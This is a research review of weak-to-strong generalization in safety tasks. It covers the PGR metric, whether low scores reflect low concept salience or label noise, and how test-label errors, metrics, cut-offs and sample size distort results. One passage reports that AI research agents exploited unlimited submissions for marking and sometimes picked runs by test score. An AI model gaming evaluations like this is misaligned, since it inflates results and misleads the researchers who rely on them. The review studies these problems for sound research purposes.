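# Telling low concept salience from label noise when weak supervision fails to elicit safety traits

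## Weak supervision, safety traits and the score that measures recovery

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model trains on labels from a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. Researchers study it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect with more advanced systems, where people will have to judge work they cannot fully check and will train the systems on judgements that contain mistakes. If a system has already learned the task, these flawed labels may be enough to draw out that ability, a process researchers call elicitation.

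Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI turned this idea into an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their large models did well on ordinary language tasks but badly at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task much closer to what developers need for safety. One explanation is that the model may represent ideas such as "harmful" or "honest", but not prominently. Another is that the labels could be noisy, since people disagree about harm more than about arithmetic.

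### How the experiment works

The experiment needs two models of different sizes and a task with reference labels, which the researchers treat as the truth. It has four steps.

1. The researchers split the training data in half and fine-tune the small model (that is, continue its training on this one task) on the reference labels of the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the second half. Its labels are usually probabilities, so a hesitant "60% likely to be correct" goes into the next step as it stands.
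3. The large model, or strong student, trains on the second half with only the weak labels to go by.
4. A separate copy of the large model trains on reference labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the labels are good.

All the models then take the same test, which the researchers mark against reference labels. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

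PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it matched the ceiling. In one example from Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. A student built on a much stronger vision model got 64.2%, and the same strong model trained on reference labels got 74.9%, which is the ceiling. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so the PGR is 41.5%.

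The student in that case was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the strong vision model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an image). The researchers trained only this classifier and left the vision model unchanged. Probes are also useful elsewhere because they give some indication of what a model already represents in an easily readable form, before further training changes it.

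### The results that started the puzzle

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tried three settings.

On 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%, and PGR was above 20% even when very weak supervisors were paired with very large students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

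The third setting was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two replies a human rater would prefer, and developers train a chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never passed 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

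The paper gives no firm explanation for this. Its list of open problems includes the difference between the language results and the reward-model results, and the question "What is a good definition of 'salience'?", both of which are still unresolved.

These results are not a clean comparison of safety with capability. Raters prefer one reply to another for many reasons besides harmlessness, and the 22 language benchmarks included four from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgement questions. Those four might show whether moral concepts are harder to elicit under otherwise similar conditions, but the published plots label the datasets with numbers instead of names, so outsiders cannot identify them.

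### Salience and label noise

A safety trait is a property, such as honesty or harmlessness, that we want a model to judge or show. Burns and colleagues would eventually like to elicit judgements such as whether an AI system's behaviour puts human life or well-being at risk and whether a given statement is true.

Concept salience is how readily training or prompting leads a model to use a concept it represents when other concepts also fit the data. A model can therefore have a concept that is not salient. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately arbitrary example, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to judge which of two poems was better. The model was not told that "better" meant containing the word "sun". The paper's method, which uses no outside labels and searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from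 one another, did no better than guessing. Any model of that size can spot the word "sun", but nothing in the task made it the natural thing to look for.

It is more worrying when a method picks up a competing feature, some other property of the inputs, instead of the intended concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political stance. Most of the methods tracked stance even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On a set of online comments, they similarly tracked toxicity instead of other properties. The methods had either no labels or labels only from a much easier task, so label errors on the target task cannot explain these failures. The study is therefore good evidence that salience alone can cause failures.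 It is weaker evidence about weak-to-strong training, where even a poor supervisor gives some information about which concept the researchers mean.

Label noise is the other possible cause, and it comes in two kinds. Random label errors are unrelated to the input, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, and a student can average them out with enough data. Imitable label errors follow a pattern, such as marking every reply that mentions drugs as harmful, and a strong student can learn that pattern too. In synthetic tests, Burns and colleagues found that label sets of equal accuracy gave very different recovery depending on which examples were wrong.

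The experiment includes mistakes in the weak labels by design, but mistakes in the reference labels are unplanned and can affect the weak supervisor, the ceiling and the marking of the test at once.

### One low score, two causes

In an early safety experiment, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) trained models to spot unsafe prompts. The weak supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a low PGR of 18%. The models were versions of GPT-2, which were small and old even then. Writing style was also possibly a competing feature in the data. The unsafe prompts came from two published collections, while ChatGPT wrote safe ones to make up a shortage, so a model could do fairly well by telling the two styles apart.

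Either cause could produce such a score when a model has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. For example, a parent asks how many painkiller tablets would be dangerous for a child, and the reply gives the threshold and the phone number of a poison line. Under a sensible written definition of harm, this reply would be acceptable. If the weak supervisor matches the reference labels on 700 of 1,000 such test replies, the student on 730 and the ceiling on 850 (all invented numbers), the student recovers 30 of the 150 labels between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 20%.

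One possibility is that the reference labels are correct and the student represents harm well enough to do better, but the weak labels fit "mentions a dangerous subject" almost as well as they fit "harmful", and the subject is more salient. The student would then learn to flag dangerous subjects, and its 270 errors would be real.

In the other version, hurried annotators reacted to the subject themselves and wrongly labeled 100 of the 1,000 replies harmful. The ceiling was trained on labels from the same annotators, so it agrees with them on 90 of the 100. The weak supervisor agrees on 50. The student agrees on only 20 because it judges the other 80 correctly, and the test marks those 80 as errors. Suppose the researchers correct the 100 labels and retrain the ceiling on corrected data, after which it gets 90 of the 100 right. The weak supervisor still scores 700 and the ceiling still scores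 850, but the student's score rises from 730 to 790. PGR therefore rises from 20% to 60%, although the student has not changed.

If low salience is the problem, more careful annotation of the reference data will mostly waste money. The effort should go into elicitation, through better prompts, extra training that makes the concept more salient, or training objectives that let the student keep its own confident answers when the weak labels disagree. Burns and colleagues tried an objective of this last kind on the language tasks, and with the smallest supervisor and the largest student it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the reference labels are at fault, the remedy is better data, with several annotators per example and a written definition of harm. Misdiagnosis could also do damage, because a developer who picks elicitation methods by their score on the faulty test above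 will favour methods that reproduce the annotators' habit.

### Reward modelling and safety tasks since 2025

Newer work complicates the 2023 pattern, including the assumption that ordinary tasks recover well. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) repeated the plain experiment on three of the original language benchmarks, and recovery ranged from respectable to almost none. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives PGR for training on weak labels without any special method.

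| Task | Weak supervisor and strong student | PGR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 46% | Lang and colleagues |
| Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 21% | Lang and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no reading (BoolQ) | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 4% | Lang and colleagues |
| Unsafe prompts | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 18% | Ye and colleagues |
| More helpful reply, three datasets | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 32%, 73%, 99% | Le and colleagues |
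| More harmless reply, three datasets | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 56%, 123%, 146% | Le and colleagues |

Recovery is not reliably lower in the safety rows than in the others. A reading task has the worst result, and the Llama students recovered more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. The Llama figures may be unreliable, though, because the weak supervisor and the ceiling were only about two to five points apart, and PGR varies widely when the gap is that small. In the same experiments with a pair of Qwen models, PGR ranged from about −90% to about 1,000%.

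Le and colleagues also tested each reward model on datasets it had not trained on. On these, the plain students fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on average, compared with 1.0 point on the dataset they had trained on. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.4 points to weak supervision. Most of the shortfall appears even with reference labels, which suggests that the datasets differ considerably in what counts as the better reply.

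Some of the 2025 evidence suggests that the problem lies in the human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues applied their label-free method to Alpaca, a dataset where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Each training label came from a single annotator, while each test label came from a majority vote of four. Labels drawn from the model itself gave clearly better results than the human training labels. The team then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet against a reward model built the same way. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. If safety concepts were generally hard to elicit from large models, one would expect the opposite. However, neither test separates harmlessness from helpfulness, and the assistants were judged by another in-house reward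 model.

Filtering weak labels can work well on ordinary tasks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict which weak labels are correct and kept only the most trustworthy ones. Students trained on those labels did nearly as well as students trained on reference labels in general knowledge, mathematics and chess. They did not test a safety task, and their recovery score is not PGR because its baseline is the untrained student instead of the weak supervisor. One of their results without filtering scores 12% on their scale and about 83% by the PGR formula.

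*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports the largest change for preference tasks. Two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preference data and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days. A low PGR on preferences is therefore not a fixed property of the task. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the agents could submit answers for marking without limit and found ways to exploit this. However, their best method did carry over to mathematics and coding.

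The result does not settle whether low salience or label noise caused the earlier low scores. Several of the agents' methods use the strong model's own judgment of each example and discount suspicious weak labels in the same step, so they would help in either case. When the authors applied one of these methods to a production preference dataset and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within statistical noise. The model's own preferences between replies were too faint to correct the labels. The authors suspect that they did not elicit those preferences properly, because they tried only a forced choice between A and B. But the preferences would also be faint if many of the pairs were close calls on which human raters would split, and the authors report no relabelling that would distinguish between these explanations.

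## The rival explanations and why a low score cannot choose between them

"Low salience" and "label noise" each cover several faults that need different remedies. Suppose again that a student should learn to recognise harmful replies but recovers only 20% of the gap. At least six faults could explain this result.

1. The strong model has no concept that matches the intended meaning of "harmful", so there is nothing to elicit.
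2. The model has the concept, but a competing feature, such as a dangerous subject, is more salient.
3. The training labels contain random errors.
4. The training labels contain imitable errors.
5. The test labels are wrong, and the student loses marks for correct answers.
6. The labels follow another definition. The annotators may have asked whether a reply would embarrass the company, while the researchers wanted to know whether it could injure someone.

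Labeling errors are easy to confuse with labels that follow a different definition. An annotator who changes the label after rereading the reply about painkillers had made an error, but one who keeps it is probably working from a different definition, and labeling more carefully will not help.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "more data" means more examples labelled by the same weak supervisor, and the probe is a linear probe trained on the best labels available.

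| Explanation | More data | Cleaner labels | Well-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | Little gain | Little gain, unless there are enough clean labels to teach the concept from scratch | Scores poorly |
| Concept less salient than a competing feature | Helps only if the weak labels favour the concept where the two differ | A few clean labels help a lot, if they cover cases where the two differ | Scores well above the student |
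| Random errors in training labels | Steady gain | Gain, though more data would also work | Scores well |
| Imitable errors in training labels | No gain, or a loss as the student copies the errors | Large gain | Scores well on clean labels, but copies the errors if trained on weak ones |
| Wrong test labels | No reliable change | Correcting the test labels changes the score without any retraining | Scores better once the test labels are correct |
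| Another definition | Student moves towards the labels' definition | No change until someone relabels under the intended definition | May score well on either definition |

The theory is strongest for random errors. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied errors whose frequency depends only on the input. They proved that a method that converges on the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges on the best classifier for the clean ones, as long as each input is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. A weak model does not meet this condition, because it mislabels the same replies every time.

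More data can therefore do harm when the student can imitate the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited weak labels should end up copying its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this on the reward-modelling task, where the student's test accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data if the supervisor was much smaller than the student. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on this task and about 15 on the language tasks, so this overfitting does not seem to explain why reward modelling did worse.

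Canavan and colleagues also saw the effect of low salience on a task with indisputable answers. They paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and added an irrelevant feature, such as extra punctuation, to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. Methods that had no labels for these problems did worse when the added feature was salient.

The predictions overlap more than they appear to in the table. Low salience and imitable errors have almost the same row, and a poor probe score could mean that the concept is absent or that the probe's own labels are bad. Better labels also help when nothing unusual is wrong. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared ways to spend a labelling budget on ordinary language tasks, with a clean label priced at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best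 up to $64, a mixture worked best at $256 to $512, and clean labels alone worked best from about $1,024. A gain from clean labels on a safety task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much they would have helped on a comparable capability task.

### Which errors reach the student

Even a precise measurement of the supervisor's accuracy does little to settle which explanation is right. Li and Cai (2026) show why in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, using a simplified setting where labels are numbers and error is average squared error. The student is a linear model, so it can learn only weighted sums of fixed features, and it has unlimited weakly labelled data.

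Training splits the supervisor's error in two. The student copies the part it can represent and drops the rest. It also has some error of its own, since even perfect labels would not let it learn a part of the truth that its features cannot express. This gives three equations:

supervisor error = copied part + dropped part

student error = copied part + error with clean labels

gain from training = dropped part − error with clean labels

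For example, a small supervisor might flag too many replies about drugs and also make idiosyncratic errors on long replies. A student with a feature for drugs but none that matches the long-reply errors would learn only to over-flag replies about drugs.

Li and Cai give an example with two possible worlds. The weak supervisors have the same average squared error in both, and the same amounts of error in the two directions, but the directions are swapped.

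| Average squared error | Filterable world | Imitable world |
|---|---|---|
| Part the student copies | 1 | 4 |
| Part the student drops | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisor, total | 5 | 5 |
| Student trained on clean labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 3 | 6 |

Training on weak labels removes 2 units of error in the filterable world and adds 1 in the imitable world. The PGR formula therefore gives a recovery of 67% in the filterable world and −33% in the imitable world, even though the supervisors are of equal quality and the ceiling is the same. More generally, a supervisor error of 5 and a clean-label error of 2 are compatible with any student error from 2 to 7.

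This extends an earlier result about a single supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define misfit as the student's remaining squared error on the weak labels after training. They prove that

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

so the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor. The proof is geometric. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor. If the truth is in the set too, a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

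Misfit is an attractive diagnostic because it needs no reference labels, but the inequality assumes that the student can represent the truth, which excludes the possibility that the concept is absent. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that allows for a small shortfall in what the student can represent and a finite amount of data. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, but their student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, in the opposite direction from ordinary training. The usual fine-tuning of a language model has no such guarantee.

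### Why some clean labels are needed

A second example from Li and Cai shows what can go wrong when the student cannot represent the truth. Each input consists of three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The student has features for u and z but not for v. The supervisor labels every input 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z.

Now suppose the truth is either u/2 + v or its negative. In the first case, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the gain from training is −1. In the second, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the gain is 3. The inputs, the weak labels, the trained student and the misfit of 1 are the same in both cases.

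Li and Cai add a second supervisor, whose gains are the reverse of the first one's. The best student learns from a mixture of the two, with a weight of 5/8 on the first supervisor if the first truth holds and 3/8 if the second does. A researcher cannot work out which mixture to use from unlabelled data, however much there is. Without error-free labels, any procedure for deciding whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths. But if the researcher knows that no other truth is possible, one error-free label is enough to identify which holds, because the two have opposite signs on every input.

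PGR avoids this problem if its reference labels are sound. Li and Cai assume that errors in the clean labels average out to zero for every kind of input, but annotators who consistently react to a dangerous subject violate that assumption. The inputs, weak labels, student predictions and reference labels could then all be the same whether the student or the annotators had misjudged the replies. To tell these cases apart, researchers need labels they have independent reason to trust, or an intervention that changes one suspected cause and holds the others fixed, such as adding label errors of a known kind.

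Work on noisy labels supports the same conclusion. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) studied labels whose error rate depends on both the input and the true label. They found that in the worst case some classification error remains, in proportion to the average rate of label errors, and that learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. Errors that depend on the input are also common in practice. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test that rejected the idea that label errors in Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset, were independent of the input.

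Several noisy labels for each item can sometimes replace a clean one. According to a theorem in *InstanT* (2023), three noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates for an item, provided that the labels are independent and each carries some information about the true class. Labels from three annotators who share a habit are not independent, and labels from three small models trained on similar text probably aren't either. Li and Cai have a comparable result for three or more supervisors, but it leaves one unknown number that can be determined only with clean labels, and its independence condition cannot be checked from unlabelled data.

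A small number of clean labels can be enough. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 were enough to judge whether training helped, with a 10% chance of error, when every comparison depended on the same missing information. With 256 unrelated comparisons, the number rose to 749. These figures depend on the noise and effect sizes in the simulations, so a real study may need a different number. Random sampling can also miss important cases. If only 1% of replies are harmless but mention a dangerous subject, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, so it would be better to search for them deliberately.

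It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. The equations above cover a linear layer trained on fixed features, and they cover fine-tuning a whole network only where that behaves approximately linearly. They also concern squared error, whereas most safety studies report accuracy, and a student's squared error can grow without changing any of its yes-or-no answers. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and they don't establish how often a supervisor's accuracy misleads in practice. The examples still show that there is no general rule for inferring the cause of a low score from the supervisor's accuracy, since any such rule would have to work in these simple cases too.

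### When an error follows a salient feature

The table treats low salience and imitable errors as separate explanations, but one set of wrong labels can involve both. Li and Cai's framework also covers ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, and this helps to show how. For a pattern of strength s in the student's features and a penalty of λ, the share of the pattern that survives training is

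s / (s + λ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 1, "dangerous subject" has a strength of 9 and "harmful" has a strength of 0.25. If the weak labels contain a mistaken signal about the subject and a correct one about harm, the student keeps 90% of the mistaken signal and only 20% of the correct one. Li and Cai do not describe strength as salience, but it is a reasonable reading. On that reading, the damage comes from label error and salience together, because the labels reward the wrong feature and that feature is prominent.

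The mix of examples also affects whether a student improves on its weak supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks where a competing feature usually goes along with the right answer, as when most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass. If the exceptions, called the minority group, make up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the student's, the student always improves on its supervisor given enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

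In Liu and colleagues' theory, both models can represent the task, so a missing concept does not explain the failure, and random label noise is a separate quantity. A safety study could have the same problem if its supervisor had seen few harmless replies about drugs and its student's data contained many. It is therefore worth checking whether the supervisor's data and the student's data have the same mix before concluding that harm is a hard concept to elicit.

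Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, come closer to a formal account of salience. They treat a language model as a mixture of concepts with different weights, and alignment as a change in those weights. In this model, training on weak labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. A similar error remains if the strong model first reads some weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels itself, because a competing concept keeps some of its weight unless the examples are impossible under it. An idealised procedure that combines the weak labels with the strong model's original outputs reaches the right answer, though the authors doubt it is practical.

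The overlap may grow as models improve. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have salient representations of what people think and say. "What a human rater would answer" would then be a competing feature that fits the raters' mistakes as well as their correct judgements. Today's students have had no comparable training in predicting small models, and in the 2023 experiments larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Experiments with small models as supervisors may therefore understate how easily a student would copy human errors.

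The overlap also limits what researchers can conclude from a successful remedy. Correcting the labels on harmless replies about drugs might restore recovery, but so might making harm more salient without changing those labels. If researchers try only the relabelling and it works, they have shown that the label errors mattered, but not that the concept was already salient. To separate the two explanations, they need an experiment that varies both label accuracy and salience.

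## Checking the score before blaming the model

A fault in the test labels, the metric or the ceiling can lower PGR even when the student has learned well. Checking for most of these faults takes little compute because it uses saved predictions and needs little new training.

Wrong test labels are common. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, compared several language models' answers with the labels in four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. Where the models' combined answer differed from the label, two experts judged the example again without seeing the label or the models' answer. They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. The lowest rate was for PAWS, a paraphrase dataset that is also among the 22 language benchmarks of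 Burns and colleagues. The real rates may be higher, since nobody rechecked labels that the models agreed with. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, cite an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten popular benchmarks, and warn that such errors can mislead researchers who choose between models by test score.

### Random errors in the test labels

Suppose that each label on a yes-or-no test has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever the input and whatever the models answer. A model with true accuracy a scores a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

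measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a

Subtracting one accuracy from another removes the added e, and the division removes the factor (1 − 2e). PGR therefore stays the same, apart from sampling error. The table shows this for an error rate of 15%.

| | True accuracy | Expected accuracy on faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Strong student | 0.74 | 0.668 |
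| Strong ceiling | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| PGR | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Random disagreement among raters in the test data therefore cannot explain why reward modelling had a lower PGR than the language tasks in 2023. Random errors in the training labels might explain it, because they can change the models.

Random errors in the test labels make PGR less precise. The gap in the example shrinks by 30%, but the models still disagree on the same items, so the sampling noise in the differences between their scores hardly changes. Researchers would need about twice as many test items for the same precision.

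### Errors that some of the models share

PGR can change a lot when the models differ in how often they agree with the wrong labels. In the next example, 10% of the test labels are wrong.

| | Accuracy where labels are correct | Agreement with the label where it is wrong | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 80% | 71% | 65% |
| Strong student | 80% | 50% | 77% | 77% |
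| Strong ceiling | 90% | 80% | 89% | 83% |
| PGR | | | 33% | 67% |

The student recovers two thirds of the gap, but the test shows one third. If q is the share of wrong labels and h is how often a model agrees with them, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy + q(2h − 1)

Scoring errors inflate the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores by 6 points each but do not inflate the student's. If h were the same for all three models, the errors would cancel out.

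This pattern is plausible because the supervisor and the ceiling train on reference labels and the student does not. The measured PGR can also be too high. If the student and the ceiling agreed with 80% of the wrong labels and the supervisor with only 50%, the measured PGR would be 57% and the true one 40%. That might happen if both large models had learned a common human prejudice that the small supervisor had missed.

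On a yes-or-no test, researchers can correct PGR by rechecking only the items on which the three models differ. An item on which all three give the same answer adds equally to all three accuracies, whichever label is right, so it doesn't affect PGR. Researchers should recheck all the items on which the models differ, including those the student apparently got right. If they recheck only the student's apparent errors, its score can rise but not fall.

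### Errors that depend on the class

Annotators may also be more likely to mislabel one class than the other. For example, a cautious annotator might mark many harmless replies as harmful but rarely mark harmful ones as harmless. A PGR calculated from ordinary accuracy is then distorted, even if the errors are random within each class.

Two other measures avoid this problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two classes. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a result about balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. In terms of balanced accuracy, it is

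measured value = (1 − α − β) × true value + (α + β)/2

where α is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and β is the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong. The same equation holds for AUC. As with random errors, the scale and the shift cancel out in PGR.

Suppose a test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless replies, and annotators mark a random 100 of the harmless ones as harmful. Then α is 1/6 and β is 0.

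| | Harmful replies judged correctly | Harmless replies judged correctly | True accuracy | Accuracy on faulty labels | Balanced accuracy on faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Strong student | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 83.3% |
| PGR | | | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy gives the correct PGR even when we don't know how many labels are wrong. Menon and colleagues also proved that, among weighted sums of the false-positive and false-negative rates, only balanced error and its multiples have this property for every combination of α and β.

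The result does not cover annotators who react to a dangerous subject, because their errors depend on what the reply is about as well as its class. Menon and colleagues (2016) showed that the best possible ranking of examples stays the same under many errors that depend on the input. Their finding applies only to that best ranking, so it does not guarantee that the AUCs of three imperfect models change by the same scale and shift. Labels with errors of this kind still need to be corrected, even if the metric is changed.

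### Rare classes and cut-offs

Accuracy can also mislead when every label is right. Suppose that 5% of replies are harmful and the weak supervisor never flags anything, which gives it an accuracy of 95%. The student catches half of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 94.65%. The ceiling catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%, for an accuracy of 98.05%. PGR is −11% by accuracy and 59% by balanced accuracy. Which figure matters more depends on how serious a missed harmful reply is compared with a false alarm, so researchers should choose the metric before they see the results.

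Burns and colleagues avoided this problem on their language tasks by roughly balancing the classes. A balanced test set is also less sensitive to labelling errors. If 5% of replies are harmful, mislabelling only 2% of the harmless ones makes 28% of the "harmful" labels wrong and shrinks the gap in balanced accuracy by the same 28%. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 replies also contains only 50 harmful ones, so estimates for that class are imprecise.

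The cut-off also affects accuracy. Models usually output a probability, and researchers count anything above 50% as a "yes". In the earlier example, where annotators marked a fifth of harmless replies as harmful, a model that learned the label frequencies perfectly would give 60% to a reply with a 50% chance of being harmful. At a cut-off of 50%, it would flag every reply whose true chance of being harmful was above 37.5%. Such a model could rank replies very well and still have poor accuracy.

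AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so if PGR is low by accuracy but high by AUC, the student probably distinguishes harmful from harmless replies but has its cut-off in the wrong place. That is much easier to fix than low concept salience. Researchers should set the cut-off by the same rule for all three models, using separate validation data. If the validation labels have class-dependent errors, a good rule is to use the share of "harmful" labels in that data as the cut-off. Menon and colleagues show that, for a model that has learned the label frequencies, this gives the best balanced accuracy on the correct labels as well as the noisy ones.

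Some training methods improve the student's cut-off as well as how well it learns the concept. The confidence objective of Burns and colleagues, which lets a student keep its confident answers, treats exactly half of each batch as positive. This gives the student information about how common each class is. They report that the balancing made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few, so a higher PGR from this objective does not always mean that the student has learned the concept better.

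### When the gap is small

Even 1,000 test items can be too few when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Suppose the supervisor gets 800 of them right, the student 810 and the ceiling 850, so PGR is 20%. Suppose also that the student and supervisor give different answers on 100 items, the ceiling and supervisor on 150, and the student and ceiling on 140. The 95% interval for PGR runs from about −26% to 56%, so the student may have learned nothing beyond its supervisor or may have recovered half the gap. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take about 13,000 items.

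A paired bootstrap gives this kind of interval without any formula. It works as follows.

1. For every test item, record whether each of the three models was right.
2. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and keep the three results for each item together.
3. Calculate the three accuracies and PGR for this sample.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the PGR values.
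5. Count how often the ceiling failed to beat the supervisor. If this happened in more than a few percent of the draws, PGR has no useful interval.

Keeping the results together matters because many items are hard for more than one model. If several items come from one question, such as yes-or-no items made from a multiple-choice question, researchers should draw whole questions instead of individual items.

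The bootstrap covers only the choice of test items, but retraining the same model with a different random seed also changes the score. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, with a gap of about 21 points. With a 5-point gap, the same variation in accuracy would make PGR uncertain by ±0.18. Researchers should therefore train each model several times and report all the runs. Choosing the best run by its test score, as the AI agents of Wen and colleagues sometimes did, would make the interval meaningless.

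Averaging PGR over several tasks also needs care. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of PGR based on AUC to compare probes on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. On a dataset about book authors, the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and PGR ranged from 5.38 to −23.80 depending on the probe. The paper describes such values as noisy and averages the AUCs before calculating any ratio. By that method, its best probe recovered 75% of the gap, whereas averaging that probe's PGRs from the eleven datasets would have given 27%.

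Very different failures can also have similar PGRs. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports a PGR of −2.43 for one pair of models on school mathematics and −2.25 for another pair on ETHICS, a set of moral judgement questions. The mathematics student was 2.4 points less accurate than its supervisor, while the ETHICS student was nearly 12 points less accurate than its supervisor.

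Papers should always give the three accuracies next to PGR. When the PGR interval is too wide to support a conclusion, they should report the student's gain over its supervisor and its shortfall from the ceiling in percentage points, with an interval for each. A reader can then tell a precise estimate of a small gain from an imprecise estimate of a large one.

### Faulty ceilings

If the labels used to train the strong ceiling are bad and the test labels are good, the ceiling will be too low and PGR too high. For example, a student at 78% with a supervisor at 70% recovers 40% of the gap to a ceiling of 90%, but 67% of the gap to a ceiling of 82%.

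Correcting only the test labels can therefore replace one error with another. In the earlier example of shared errors, the true PGR of 67% still used a ceiling trained on the faulty labels. If a ceiling retrained on corrected labels reached 90% on the whole test, PGR would be 48%, which is above the original 33% but below 67%.

The ceiling should also get any extra training that the student gets. Burns and colleagues first trained some reward-model students on the text of the dialogues, without the preference labels, and gave the ceiling the same extra training. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the old ceiling, they would have counted a general improvement in the model as better recovery from weak labels.

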